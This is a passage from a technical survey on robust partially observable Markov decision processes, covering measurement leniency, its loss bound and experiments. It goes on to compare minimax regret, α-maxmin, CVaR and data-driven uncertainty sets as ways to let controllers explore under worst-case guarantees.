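The second condition lets the designer choose among lenient versions of π. Krale and colleagues look for the one with the highest expected return in a milder model. For that model, they suggest using the most likely transition probabilities if the designer has a distribution over them. Their experiments use three other models. The average model takes the midpoint of each interval, the optimistic model takes the values most favourable to the controller, and the pessimistic model takes the values that would be worst if the controller could always see its state.

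The policies take the same control action at any given belief, but their actions at a given step may differ. An extra measurement can be worthwhile because it changes the belief, and the controller then takes the action π prescribes for the new belief.

In LUCKY-UNLUCKY, with a measuring cost of 0.2 and *p*<sub>max</sub> = 0.9, the worst-case policy takes the safe action without looking and earns 0. Once it knows the state, the same policy takes the risky action in the lucky state and the safe one in the unlucky state. A lenient version may therefore measure first, and earns 0.8 − *p* on average:

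| True chance of the unlucky state | Worst-case policy: safe, no reading | Lenient policy: measure, then act | Risky action, no reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Leniency loses at most 0.1 in the worst case. This is less than the fee because, even at *p* = 0.9, one reading in ten reveals the lucky state. If the true *p* is 0.5, leniency gains 0.3. A gambler who took the risky action without measuring would do slightly better than the lenient policy at *p* = 0.1 but far worse at *p* = 0.9.

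### Why the controller needs two beliefs

The lenient controller has to maintain two beliefs about the state. It uses the belief predicted by the worst-case model to choose the control action, and the belief predicted by the milder model to determine how much a reading is worth. Without a reading, the two beliefs can diverge because the models predict different movements. A reading resets both to the observed state.

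Calculating measuring value from a single belief can undervalue a measurement, as the optimistic model for LUCKY-UNLUCKY shows. In that model *p* is 0, so the system is certain to reach the lucky state. An ordinary calculation therefore gives a measuring value of −0.2, because a reading would remove no uncertainty. But the lenient controller still chooses its control actions using the worst-case belief, which puts probability 0.9 on the unlucky state. Without a reading, it will play safe and earn 0. With one, it will learn that it is in the lucky state, take the risky action and earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The reading is worth 0.8 because it corrects a belief that would otherwise lead to the wrong action.

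The lenient controller can also make the opposite mistake and take a wasteful measurement, one whose result it cannot use. Krale and colleagues give an example with two possible next states in which the worst-case controller would take the same safe action. Under a milder model in which a risky action usually succeeds, it would be worth measuring to find out which state the system is in and taking the risky action in the right one. But the lenient controller would measure and then not take the risky action in either state.

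The correct calculation takes the rewards and movements from the milder model, and the control actions from the worst-case policy. The expected return with a reading is then

$$r - c + \gamma \sum_{s'} q(s')\, W(s')$$

where *r* is the immediate reward that the milder model predicts and *q*(*s′*) is the probability it gives to landing in state *s′*. *W*(*s′*) is the return it predicts from there if the controller keeps to the worst-case policy's control actions and chooses its later readings as well as possible. The corresponding formula without a reading has no simple form, so Krale and colleagues again assume that the uncertainty disappears one step later. (Their final shortened formula credits the measured state with the best action under the milder model instead of the worst-case policy's action. Read literally, it would bring back the wasted reading in their own example.)

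The resulting rule also contains a slip. Krale and colleagues write that the measuring value must be non-negative in both the milder model and the worst-case model, but under their formula the controller measures if either one is non-negative. The formula must be right, because requiring both would make the policy drop some of its original measurements and add none, which is the reverse of leniency and violates the first condition.

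### The price of extra readings

Krale and colleagues state the guarantee as follows. If *V*(π, *b*) is the worst-case return of policy π from belief *b*, then for any lenient version

$$V(\pi,b) - V(\pi_{\text{ML}},b) \le \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n c = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

With *c* = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the loss is at most 0.2. The formula is the same as the one for the act-then-measure heuristic, but here the loss is relative to the original policy's own worst case. The bound does not depend on the width of the intervals or on the milder model, so a badly chosen milder model can at most waste the measuring fee at every step.

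Whether 0.2 is small depends on the rewards. It is large in a task where reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. The bound also grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1, reaching 10 at γ = 0.999 with the same fee. The appendix therefore gives a tighter bound for designers who allow extra readings only at certain beliefs. If the controller will visit those beliefs at most *N* times on average, the sum can stop at *n* = *N*. With *N* = 4 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit falls from 0.2 to about 0.045.

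Limiting the loss in worst-case return does not guarantee any gain. If the real system behaves like the worst model, the lenient policy takes measurements that reduce its return.

### Does the proof hold for every base policy?

The theorem claims the bound for any policy π. Its proof compares π with its lenient version at a belief where only the lenient version measures. Both take the same control action, so the immediate difference is *c*. The proof then needs the future to be no worse for having looked, and for this it uses the inequality

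$$V\big(\pi, b'(b,\langle a,0\rangle)\big) \le V\big(\pi, b'(b,\langle a,1\rangle)\big)$$

The inequality means that, ignoring the fee, the policy's worst-case return without a reading is never higher than its return with one. Repeating the argument at each later step adds at most *c* per step, discounted, which gives the bound. Krale and colleagues assert the inequality for every policy but do not prove it.

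For an arbitrary policy, no bound based on the measurement fee *c* alone can limit the loss that leniency may cause. Consider a policy that takes a harmless action worth 0 whenever the state is uncertain, and an action worth −10 whenever the state is known. Without leniency, it never measures and earns 0. Its lenient version may measure once, and then loses 10 on top of the fee. The policy is absurd, but the definition of leniency does not exclude it, and a learned policy might have a milder form of the same defect if its training rarely included exact readings.

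The inequality does hold for the optimal worst-case policy, and it follows from two facts. First, *Robust partially observable Markov decision process* (Osogami, 2015) proved that the optimal worst-case value is a convex function of the belief, so the value at an uncertain belief is never higher than the probability-weighted average of the values at the states it mixes. Measuring therefore could not lower the value if nature used the same transition probabilities whether or not the controller measured. Second, nature has the same intervals to choose from in both cases, so against a controller that doesn't measure, it can always make the choice it would have made against one that does, or a choice that is worse for the controller.

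The policies in the experiments fall between these two cases, because they come from the heuristic. A small extension of the example from *Act-Then-Measure* shows that the inequality can fail for them too. State X is the original state, which offers a steady reward or slightly more with constant measurement. In a second state, Y, only the action for the steady reward earns anything. A heuristic controller that thinks X and Y equally likely takes the steady reward and never needs to measure. If a lenient version measures and finds X, it switches to the option that needs constant measurement. With *c* = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, it loses 0.01 for the first measurement and a further 0.19 half of the time, for an expected loss of 0.105. The measurement has made the later actions worse, although the total loss is still below the bound of 0.2. The proof does not establish whether the bound holds for every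 policy the robust heuristic can produce.

A designer can avoid the problem by checking that, from every state the base policy might observe, it guarantees at least as much as it would have without knowing the state.

### The experiments

Krale and colleagues compared three kinds of planner. RATM is the robust heuristic. MLATM is its lenient version, whose milder model can be average, optimistic or pessimistic. ATM is the original heuristic, which plans either for the average model (ATM-avg) or for the fixed model that would be worst if the controller could always see its state (ATM-pes).

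On the two small examples, RATM measured exactly when it should by the worst-case standard, and the lenient versions measured more often, as intended. But some lenient versions were erratic, measuring in only about half of the episodes at certain measurement costs. Krale and colleagues attribute this to ties. In A-B, the two blind actions are equally good in the worst case, and the program picks one at random when it calculates the value of measuring. In the pessimistic model, the system always reaches the state that suits *a*, so measuring looks useless if the program picked *a* and valuable if it picked *b*.

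The third test was SNAKEMAZE, a 10 × 10 grid with a single path that winds back and forth. The controller earns 1 at the end of the path, but loses a little for every step before it and 0.01 for each reading. In each direction it can make a safe move, which covers one or two cells with equal probability, or a risky move, which covers three cells but fails 40% of the time. The parameter α sets the uncertainty. The true probability of any outcome can be up to 1/α times the modelled one, so the model is exact when α = 1 and less certain as α falls.

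With these intervals, the better move depends on α. When the model is exact, a risky move covers 1.8 cells on average and a safe one 1.5. At α = 0.6, nature can raise the chance that a risky move fails to 0.67 and the chance that a safe move covers only one cell to 0.83. The average then falls to 1.0 cells for a risky move and about 1.17 for a safe one, so safe moves are better. Ignoring the turns in the path, the two kinds of move are equally good at α = 0.7.

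Leniency did not help when the planners had the right value of α, and for α below 0.7 the average and optimistic lenient versions did slightly worse than the more conservative planners. Leniency helped when the planners overestimated the uncertainty. Krale and colleagues had every planner assume α = 0.6 and then ran the policies with real values from 0.55 to 1, averaging 50 runs for each point. The two lenient versions still did slightly worse when the real uncertainty was high, but they beat the more conservative planners once the real α was above about 0.7.

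In this maze, a good controller measures its position only to find out whether it has reached the end of a row and can move down. A planner that assumes α = 0.6 predicts that safe moves will cover 1.17 cells each and that crossing a row will therefore take nearly eight moves. If the model is exact, six are enough on average. The worst-case controller therefore tends to measure too late. A lenient controller also uses a less pessimistic prediction, so it has reason to measure sooner.

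The last and much larger test, DRONE, is a simplified flight along a corridor with a bend, with 39,204 combinations of position and velocity, 25 possible accelerations and random gusts. The controller receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far end and nothing if it hits a wall. Krale and colleagues averaged 100 runs per setting when the planners assumed the right amount of uncertainty and 50 when they assumed the wrong amount. They found no significant difference between the robust planner and its lenient versions in either case. The worst gusts push the drone towards a wall, so a pessimistic controller already measures often to avoid a crash, and leniency makes little difference.

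SNAKEMAZE and DRONE therefore differ in the same way as LUCKY-UNLUCKY and A-B. Leniency helps when pessimism makes a measurement look pointless, but has no effect when pessimism already makes it look urgent. A designer can often tell which case applies by asking whether the worst outcome increases or reduces the controller's need for information about its state.

RATM and its lenient versions reached the end of the DRONE corridor more often than either ATM planner, but ATM-pes came out slightly ahead after subtracting the measuring fees when the planners had the right uncertainty. Krale and colleagues had expected ATM-pes to do well, because the tests favour it. Computing nature's true best reply took too much computation, so they ran the policies against the reply that would be worst for a controller that always sees its state. ATM-pes plans for exactly that model. Unlike nature in A-B,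 this opponent never exploits a controller's decision not to look. The returns from both large tests therefore measure performance against a weaker opponent, not the quantity that the theorem bounds.

Some of the same researchers later addressed this problem in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs* (Krale, Bovy and colleagues, 2025). They found that in some test problems a planner can reach an optimal policy by considering only a simple subset of nature's strategies, so those problems cannot show whether it copes with a more capable opponent. They built three benchmarks that require planning against such an opponent. They also developed a way to evaluate a fixed policy by turning nature's side of the game into an ordinary Markov decision process. Evaluating lenient policies this way would show how much worst-case return they give up.

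### Sensors that are noisy, or that do harm

Krale and colleagues assume that readings are complete and free of error, and they leave partial and noisy readings to future work. If the controller knows a sensor's error rates exactly, convexity still ensures that a noisy reading does not lower the optimal worst-case value before the fee is subtracted.

A sensor of unknown accuracy is more dangerous, as the earlier example with two coins shows. The announcement that the coins match works like a sensor reading of the first coin, with an accuracy anywhere between 10% and 90%. This reading has no measuring fee, yet it lowers the agent's guaranteed return from 1 to 0. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the fee can hold for sensors like this.

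Sensors lose accuracy through wear or calibration drift that their designers fail to model. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents Robust Interval Search, an algorithm that calculates how much deviation in the sensor model a given policy can tolerate. A designer could use this kind of analysis to check whether a lenient policy's readings are reliable enough to act on, but it starts from a finished policy and does not determine when to measure.

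Another line of work relaxes the assumption that a requested measurement always arrives. In *Act-Then-Measure* and in RAM-MDPs, an action either always reveals the next state or never does. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) lets the probability of an observation vary with the action. The model in which an agent accepts a lower reward to measure the state is a special case, where every action has two versions, one with observation probability 0 and one with probability 1.

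Measuring can also change the system. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) study an app that encourages people to walk. Each day the app can survey the user to find out how committed they are, and it can suggest a walk. Too many surveys make users disengage, which makes the suggestions less effective. The paper splits the advantage of measuring into two parts. The immediate part is the gain from knowing the state when choosing the next action, and it is never negative. The delayed part is the difference between being in that state after a survey and being in it without one, and it can be negative by any amount.

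They tested a learning algorithm on 42 simulated users, modelled on participants in a real study called HeartSteps, and repeated each experiment 50 times. When surveys did no harm, always sending one worked best and the algorithm that chose when to measure came close behind. When surveys did a very small amount of harm and knowing the user's commitment mattered for the suggestions, choosing when to measure clearly won. With somewhat greater harm, never measuring did best over the length of the experiment, because the selective algorithm first had to learn that surveys were harmful. (The discussion of the results swaps the names of the two levels of harm. The layout of the figure implies this order.)

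The results do not test leniency, because these users are not adversaries and the algorithm maximises average return. But they identify a harm that leniency's bound omits, since the bound counts the fee *c* and assumes that measuring does not change the system. A lenient app that sent an extra survey whenever an optimistic model predicted a benefit could drive users away while staying within its allowance for fees.

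### Readings, data and risky trials

Measurement leniency produces readings of the state, but the milder model includes only their value for improving control decisions, not what a series of them might reveal about the transition probabilities. Timing matters if a designer wants to use the readings to estimate those probabilities. Readings on consecutive steps show where a single move led, while a reading after ten blind moves shows only their combined result. A lenient policy won't necessarily take readings on consecutive steps.

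Gao and colleagues draw a related distinction between hidden states and hidden rewards, where observing either one carries a penalty. A controller that measures its rewards can eventually stop, because its estimate of the average becomes accurate. A controller that measures a randomly changing state may have to keep measuring even when it knows the model perfectly. So frequent measurement doesn't show that a controller is learning about the model, and a controller that rarely measures may have little left to learn.

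Leniency also cannot make a controller try anything new. In the ten-step example with a safe arm and a risky arm, the controller already sees every payoff, so it can learn about the risky arm only by pulling it. Pulling an arm is a control action, and the definition requires the lenient policy to keep the worst-case policy's choice of the safe arm. Leniency likewise doesn't help a control engineer who needs to apply an input to find out which way it pushes the system. If a designer did allow such trials, the bound would not cover them, because a trial can lose far more than a sensor fee and may leave the system unable to recover.

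More recent work on planning with hidden states changes the uncertainty set instead. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, look for one policy that does well under every model on a finite list, which might come from experts who disagree about how a system works. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) has the same aim. Its method repeatedly finds the model on which the current policy does worst and improves the policy there, limiting it to a finite memory to keep the search manageable. In both cases one model on the list is true for the whole run, as with static nature and the two risky arms. Observations can then help rule models out, so a worst-case policy with enough memory may already benefit from gathering them, including through control actions that leniency would never add.

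The designer can also decide where to put sensors before the run begins. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) studies how to choose which locations get a working sensor when the budget allows only a few, so that the best policy still meets a target for its expected total. This suits sensors that are expensive to install but almost free to use, because a fee per reading would misrepresent their cost.

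## Which other criteria reward learning while still guarding against bad models?

In the ten-step example with one risky arm, the worst-case policy never tries that arm, because trying it earns 10 in the good model and 3.6 in the bad one, while always playing safe earns 4 in both. Measurement leniency does not change this choice. To make the controller try the risky arm, a designer has to rank plans by something other than their worst return. Decision theorists have proposed several other criteria, and each gives up part of the worst-case guarantee.

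### Minimax regret

A minimax-regret controller compares each plan with the best plan for the true model and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \Big( \max_{\pi'} V_{\pi',P} - V_{\pi,P} \Big)$$

In the ten-step example, the best plan earns 10 in the good model and 4 in the bad one.

| Plan | Regret in the good model | Regret in the bad model | Largest regret |
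|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the safe arm | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Always use the risky arm | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Try the risky arm once, then use the better arm | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Make that trial with probability 0.9375, otherwise play safe | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

So the controller explores without needing probabilities for the two models. Over 1,000 steps, the largest regret from always playing safe would grow to 600, while the largest regret from a trial would stay at 0.4.

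The criterion limits regret but not the loss in worst-case return. Suppose a failed trial also broke the machine, so that the plan earned nothing in the bad model. Its regret in that model would be 4, below the regret of 6 for always playing safe. A controller that couldn't randomise would run the trial and give up its guaranteed return of 4. One that could randomise would run the trial with probability 0.6, and its expected return in the bad model would be only 1.6.

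Minimax regret is also sensitive to very favourable models, which a worst-case controller ignores. If the designer adds a model in which the risky arm gives a reward of 100 per step, always playing safe has a regret of 996, and a minimax-regret controller will run almost any trial to avoid that regret.

Adding an option can change the controller's choice even if the controller rejects that option. Suppose that, before the first step, the controller could swap the whole run for a contract that pays 11 in the bad model and nothing in the good one. The benchmark in the bad model rises to 11, so the largest regret is 7.4 for the trial, 7 for always playing safe and 10 for the contract. Without randomising, the controller now plays safe, although the returns of its original plans have not changed.

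### Regret over many steps

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows how to calculate a policy's regret one step at a time. Each action adds the loss from taking it once and then acting optimally. In the bad model each risky pull adds 0.4, and in the good model each safe pull adds 0.6.

For rectangular sets, Rigter and colleagues conclude that nature may as well choose a new model at every step and that the controller needs no memory, so dynamic programming can find the policy. But the risky arm is a counterexample for controllers that can remember. If the run ends with probability 0.1 after each step instead of after exactly ten steps, there is one recurring decision and the expected totals stay the same. The set is rectangular because only one arm is uncertain. In the game that Rigter and colleagues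 solve, nature can use the bad model whenever the controller pulls the risky arm and the good model whenever it plays safe. Each risky pull then adds 0.4 to the regret and each safe pull adds 0.6, so the solution is to pull the risky arm forever, however often it fails. The largest regret of that policy is 4, compared with 0.4 for a single trial.

The counterexample works because regret links nature's choices even when the uncertainty set does not. The regret of a safe pull depends on what the risky arm would have yielded. Minimax regret can therefore reward learning even with a rectangular set, where learning cannot raise the guaranteed return, but only if the planner assumes that nature keeps one model for the whole run.

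For sets that are not rectangular, Rigter and colleagues allow the model to change only between blocks of *n* steps. Longer blocks bring the result closer to true minimax regret, but computing time can grow very quickly with *n*. To limit the computation, they let the policy within a block depend only on the current state and time step, not on the full history.

They tested the method on three kinds of problem. One was a week of medical decisions with 20 levels of health, three treatments and 15 models of how a patient might respond, repeated for 250 randomly generated cases. In the others, a rescue robot crossed a grid with swamps and obstacles in uncertain places, and an underwater glider travelled through the Norwegian Sea with 12 hourly forecasts of the currents. Longer blocks reduced the largest regret. On the robot and glider problems, the method with long enough blocks also beat the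 best fixed policy that ignores the time step. The exact solver for that policy did not finish the medical problems within the 600-second limit.

Rigter and colleagues attribute the improvement to their policies' limited memory. But a policy that remembers only the time cannot try an action once and switch if it fails, unless the state itself records the failure. The experiments therefore support minimax regret as a less cautious criterion, but they don't show that the planner chose actions in order to learn.

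### Splitting a population

The economist Charles Manski applies minimax regret to planners who treat many people. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009), he imagines a fatal disease, x-pox, with two proposed treatments. One of them works, but nobody knows which, and giving a person both is fatal. A single patient has to gamble, but a health agency can give each treatment to half the population and be certain that half will survive.

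That split is best under both the worst-case criterion and minimax regret, much as the worst-case controller explored when one of two risky arms was guaranteed to give a reward. The criteria disagree when there is a safe alternative. Suppose an existing treatment cures 40% of patients, and a new one cures either everyone or no one. If the agency gives the new treatment to a fraction *δ* of patients, its regret is 0.6(1 − *δ*) if the treatment works and 0.4*δ* if it does not. The larger of these is smallest at *δ* = 0.6, where both equal 0.24, so minimax regret gives the new treatment to 60% of patients. The worst-case planner would give it to nobody.

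More generally, if the existing treatment has a cure rate of *s* and the new one has a rate somewhere between *L* and *U*, with *s* between those limits, the same calculation gives

$$\delta = \frac{U-s}{U-L}$$

The split also works as an experiment. Manski points out that if x-pox arrived in two waves, treating some of the first wave each way would show how to treat the second. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* turns this idea into the adaptive minimax-regret rule, which applies the criterion to each new group of patients using what the planner knows by then. In the example above, if data from the first group narrowed the new treatment's cure rate to between 0.3 and 0.7, 75% of the next group would get the new treatment. If the data showed a rate of at least 0.4, every later patient would get it.

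The adaptive rule produces information only as a by-product. It sets each group's split by that group's own regret and does not enlarge an early trial to benefit later patients. Still, it provides data that would otherwise be missing where institutions favour existing policies. Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that this preference can stop a society from learning the merits of innovations.

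Splitting patients between treatments can greatly reduce the guaranteed cure rate. In the 40% example, the rate falls from 40% to 16%, because the treatment given to 60% of patients might be useless. The split also gives identical patients different treatments. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, finds that when the best policy is unclear, minimax regret always leads to a split, unless fixed costs are large or the planner has ethical objections to one. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2025) again discusses learning over a sequence of groups and the possible preference for equal treatment.

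### Mixing the worst case with the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in the early 1950s, which economists now also call α-maxmin. It scores each plan by its worst and best returns, with a weight α on the worst:

$$\alpha \times \text{worst return} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{best return}$$

In the ten-step example, a trial scores 3.6α + 10(1 − α), or 10 − 6.4α, and always playing safe scores 4, so the controller makes the trial when α is below 0.9375. If a failed trial scored 0 instead of 3.6, the controller would make the trial only when α is below 0.6. A higher α gives more protection against a bad trial, but only α = 1 preserves the full worst-case guarantee.

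Saghafian (2018), in *Ambiguous partially observable Markov decision processes*, uses this criterion for systems whose states are hidden and whose transition and observation probabilities are uncertain. The value of a belief *b* with *t* steps to go is

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big\{ r(b,a) + \gamma \big[ \alpha \min_m h(b,a,m) + (1-\alpha) \max_m h(b,a,m) \big] \Big\}$$

where *r* is the expected immediate reward and *h* is the expected value of the next belief if model *m* is true. A planner can solve this equation by dynamic programming, comparing the models afresh at every step.

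That convenience removes the reward for learning which model is true. Applied one step at a time to the ten-step example, the rule scores every risky pull at 1 − α and every safe pull at 0.4. Whatever it observes, the controller therefore always pulls the risky arm if α is below 0.6 and never does if α is above 0.6. Saghafian says that his goal is not to reduce ambiguity through learning. By contrast, the planner in *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) updates a probability distribution over the models and maximises the expected return across them.

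Information about the hidden state is also not always valuable under the mixed criterion. In an example from Saghafian, a central bank sees imperfect signals of unemployment, chooses among three inflation targets and has three possible models of the economy. With α = 0.95 and three periods to go, the value is not a convex function of the belief, so at some beliefs a free and fully understood signal about unemployment could lower the computed value. Saghafian proves that this cannot happen if, for each action, one model's signals are merely noisier versions of the signals in every other model.

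Economists often treat α, the level of pessimism, as a matter of taste. Saghafian cites studies of portfolio choices that fit the criterion, but an engineer can't use investors' attitudes to ambiguity to decide how cautious a valve controller should be. In his numerical experiment, the α with the smallest loss from not knowing the true model was strictly between 0 and 1, and small changes to it didn't change the policy. A designer could choose α the same way by simulating the candidate models, but would still have to decide how much a loss in one model matters compared with a loss in another.

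### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction φ of outcomes (most papers call this fraction α). At φ = 1 it is the expected return, and as φ approaches 0 it becomes the worst case. Calculating it requires a probability for each model.

With even odds on the two models, the worst half of a trial's outcomes all earn 3.6. If φ is larger than 0.5, some outcomes from the good model enter the average:

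$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varphi = \frac{0.5 \times 3.6 + (\varphi - 0.5) \times 10}{\varphi} = 10 - \frac{3.2}{\varphi}$$

This exceeds the safe arm's 4 when φ is above 0.53. In general, the threshold is about 1.07 times the probability of the bad model, so a controller that assigns the bad model a 10% probability explores once φ exceeds about 0.11.

Equivalently, nature can change the models' probabilities but cannot multiply any of them by more than 1/φ. At φ = 0.6, it can raise the bad model's probability from 0.5 to 0.83, whereas a strict worst-case opponent could raise it to 1. At 0.83, a trial is worth 4.67, so the controller makes it.

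Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) build a planner on this idea in *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*. An adversary changes the initial belief within the allowed limits, a model is drawn at random from the changed belief, and the controller acts in that model while remembering what it observes. Because the model stays fixed, observations help with later decisions. Sharma and colleagues contrast this with ordinary robust planning, where evidence that makes a model less likely without ruling it out leaves the worst case unchanged.

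Their algorithm lets the two sides improve against each other. The controller searches a tree of possible actions and observations for a good reply to nature's average belief so far. Nature then solves a small optimisation problem to find the belief that hurts the controller's average policy most. Sharma and colleagues prove that one version converges to an optimal policy. A faster version gave similar results but lacks that proof.

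Tree search alone does not give a planner a reason to experiment in the real system. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) describes a tree search that uses the worst-case rewards and transitions at every point in the tree. Such a planner may still avoid actions in the real system that it has tried many times in simulation.

In their larger test, Sharma and colleagues simulated a patient with 20 possible health levels, where 0 is death and treatment starts at 3. The planner looked four steps ahead to choose among three treatments, with 15 possible patterns of response. One pattern had a prior probability of 0.25, and the others shared the remaining probability equally. They ran each setting 500 times, then examined how the policies would perform if the prior were wrong. Planning for the expected return did best under the stated prior but got worse quickly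 as the true distribution moved away from it. The policy for φ = 0.2 had a lower expected return under the stated prior but was less sensitive to errors in it. At φ = 0.6, the planner gained some robustness with a small loss of expected return.

### Bad models and bad luck

Sharma and colleagues average out the randomness within each model before applying CVaR, so their controller guards only against having the wrong model. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total return, which also guards against bad luck under the right model. In this formulation, nature is an adversary with a single budget for making bad models or unlucky events more likely. Making an unlikely event more likely leaves less of the budget for later steps, so the planner tracks what remains.

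Rigter and colleagues used a betting game as one of their tests. The player starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The probability of winning is unknown, but its prior mean is 10/11, which strongly favours the player. They played 2,000 games with each planner, drawing a new winning probability from the prior for each game.

| What the planner maximises | Mean of the worst 3% | Mean of the worst 20% | Mean of all games |
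|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at φ = 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| CVaR at φ = 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Expected return | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

At φ = 0.03, the player hardly ever bets. The first bet loses with probability 1/11, about 9%, which is more than 3%, so nature can make that loss certain. As in the ten-step example, a small enough φ stops the player from exploring. A player who never bets never finds out that the odds are good, because the money stays at 10 whatever happens.

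At φ = 0.2, the player bets and does better in the worst fifth of games than the planner that maximises expected return, but its mean return over all games is lower. It also loses everything in the worst 3% of games. CVaR protects only the average over the chosen fraction, so the worst outcomes within it can still be disastrous.

In the second test, a car chose a route along four types of road with unknown travel times. Compared with maximising expected return, planning at φ = 0.2 raised the mean return on the worst fifth of journeys from 21.46 to 27.76 but lowered the overall mean from 50.16 to 38.33. It also increased search time from about 74 to 205 seconds per journey. Rigter and colleagues report returns but not how often either planner chose an action to gain information, so the results don't show how much exploration the protection allows.

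### What the designer has to supply

The table compares the criteria on the ten-step example and on the version where a failed trial leaves the controller with nothing. It assumes that the controller does not randomise.

| Criterion | Extra input needed | Tries the risky arm if a failed trial leaves 3.6 | Tries it if a failed trial leaves 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | None | Never | Never |
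| Minimax regret | None | Always | Always |
| Worst and best case mixed | Weight α on the worst case | α below 0.9375 | α below 0.6 |
| CVaR with even odds | Prior and fraction φ | φ above 0.53 | φ above 0.83 |

A designer can set α or φ so that the controller avoids trials that could be ruinous but still runs those that risk only a small loss. Setting α to 0.8 or φ to 0.7 does this. Minimax regret has no such setting. But the right value of α or φ depends on the length of the run. Over 1,000 steps, if a failed trial loses 0.4, the mixed criterion explores at any α below about 0.999, so a weight that looks very cautious in a short run may have almost no effect in a long one.

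CVaR also depends on the prior. It protects against moderate errors in the prior because nature can raise a model's probability by a factor of up to 1/φ, but a model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, however small φ is. If φ is smaller than every model's prior probability, nature can make any one of them certain. This resembles the setting of Bovy and colleagues, whose worst-case planner faces a finite list of models. They show that such a problem is a special case of one in which an opponent picks the controller's initial belief from a set.

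### Uncertainty sets that change with data

A designer can instead keep the worst-case criterion and update the uncertainty set. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) does this with an interval for each transition probability. The method treats the initial bounds as if they came from a chosen number of earlier observations. Suppose the initial interval is 0.1 to 0.9, weighted as 10 observations, and the outcome then occurs in 50 of 100 trials. The new lower bound is (1 + 50)/110, or about 0.46, and the new upper bound is (9 + 50)/110, or about 0.54. The planner can compute a worst-case policy for the current intervals at any time.

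Updating the intervals does not make a worst-case controller explore. In the ten-step example, a controller that updates its intervals after every step still never pulls the risky arm, so its information about that arm never improves. Observations of that arm have to come from another source, such as a separate exploration policy or past records.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the controller cautious by applying CVaR to its current belief about the transition probabilities. The resulting value estimates tend to be lower than the true values but approach them as data accumulate, so the caution fades. To explore, the paper's algorithms choose actions by posterior sampling, which draws a model at random from the current belief, so options with uncertain payoffs sometimes look attractive. For a class of bandit problems with linear payoffs, the paper proves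 that regret against the best choices for the true model grows more slowly than the number of steps.

Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add an uncertainty bonus to a worst-case estimate. They centre the uncertainty set on the average of the current belief about the transition probabilities and move the centre as data arrive, but they keep the radius fixed because recalculating it after every observation would be too difficult. Suppose an arm's true probability of paying 1 is 0.55, and the radius lets that probability fall by 0.2. The worst-case payoff will settle at 0.35 however much data the controller collects, so the controller will rate the arm below a safe payoff of 0.4. This makes sense if the system may really change by that much, but not if the 0.2 only reflected a shortage of data.

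The bonus comes from what Derman and colleagues call the uncertainty robust Bellman equation. It computes an upper bound *w* on the variance of each worst-case estimate, adding up the uncertainty from later steps. The uncertainty about a single step shrinks in proportion to the number of times the controller has tried that action. The controller then picks the action with the highest

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) + \zeta_a \sqrt{w(s,a)}$$

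where *Q̂* is the worst-case estimate and *ζ<sub>a</sub>* is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the estimates are 3.6 for trying the risky arm and 4 for playing safe, and only the risky arm is uncertain, with √*w* = 2. The controller tries it whenever *ζ<sub>a</sub>* is above 0.2, which happens about 42% of the time. When √*w* has fallen to 0.2, the chance is about 2%. So the bonus produces new data, while the updated set only uses what arrives.

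For larger problems, Derman and colleagues use a neural network and keep the whole uncertainty set fixed, so only the bonus changes with new data. They tested this on a simulated rover that had to cross a 10 × 10 grid within 200 steps, where each move towards the goal could end the run in failure. They trained the rover with a failure probability of 0.005 and an uncertainty set of 15 probabilities drawn between 0 and 1. The ordinary worst-case controller never reached the goal, even when the failure probability was 0.005, because it avoided moving towards it. The version with the bonus reached the goal and was less sensitive to higher failure probabilities than a controller that explored without a worst-case estimate.

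In another test, the controller balanced a pole on a cart while the pole's length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. The version with the bonus learned more slowly at first but recovered after the change, while the ordinary worst-case controller did not regain its best score. These results support adding the bonus, but Derman and colleagues acknowledge that the neural-network version violates several assumptions behind their equation. Their theorem bounds the variance of the estimates, but not the return that the controller may lose by acting on the bonus. A large enough random number can make the controller choose an action with a disastrous estimated worst-case return.

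## How can a controller explore under a hard worst-case limit?

A designer can first set a hard limit, such as a maximum worst-case loss, a stability condition or a minimum return, and then let the controller gather information only within that limit.

### Planning for a smaller uncertainty set

Umenberger and colleagues do this for linear systems with a quadratic cost, which adds up weighted squares of the states and inputs. They divide the run into epochs, and in each epoch the controller applies

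$$u_t = Kx_t + e_t$$

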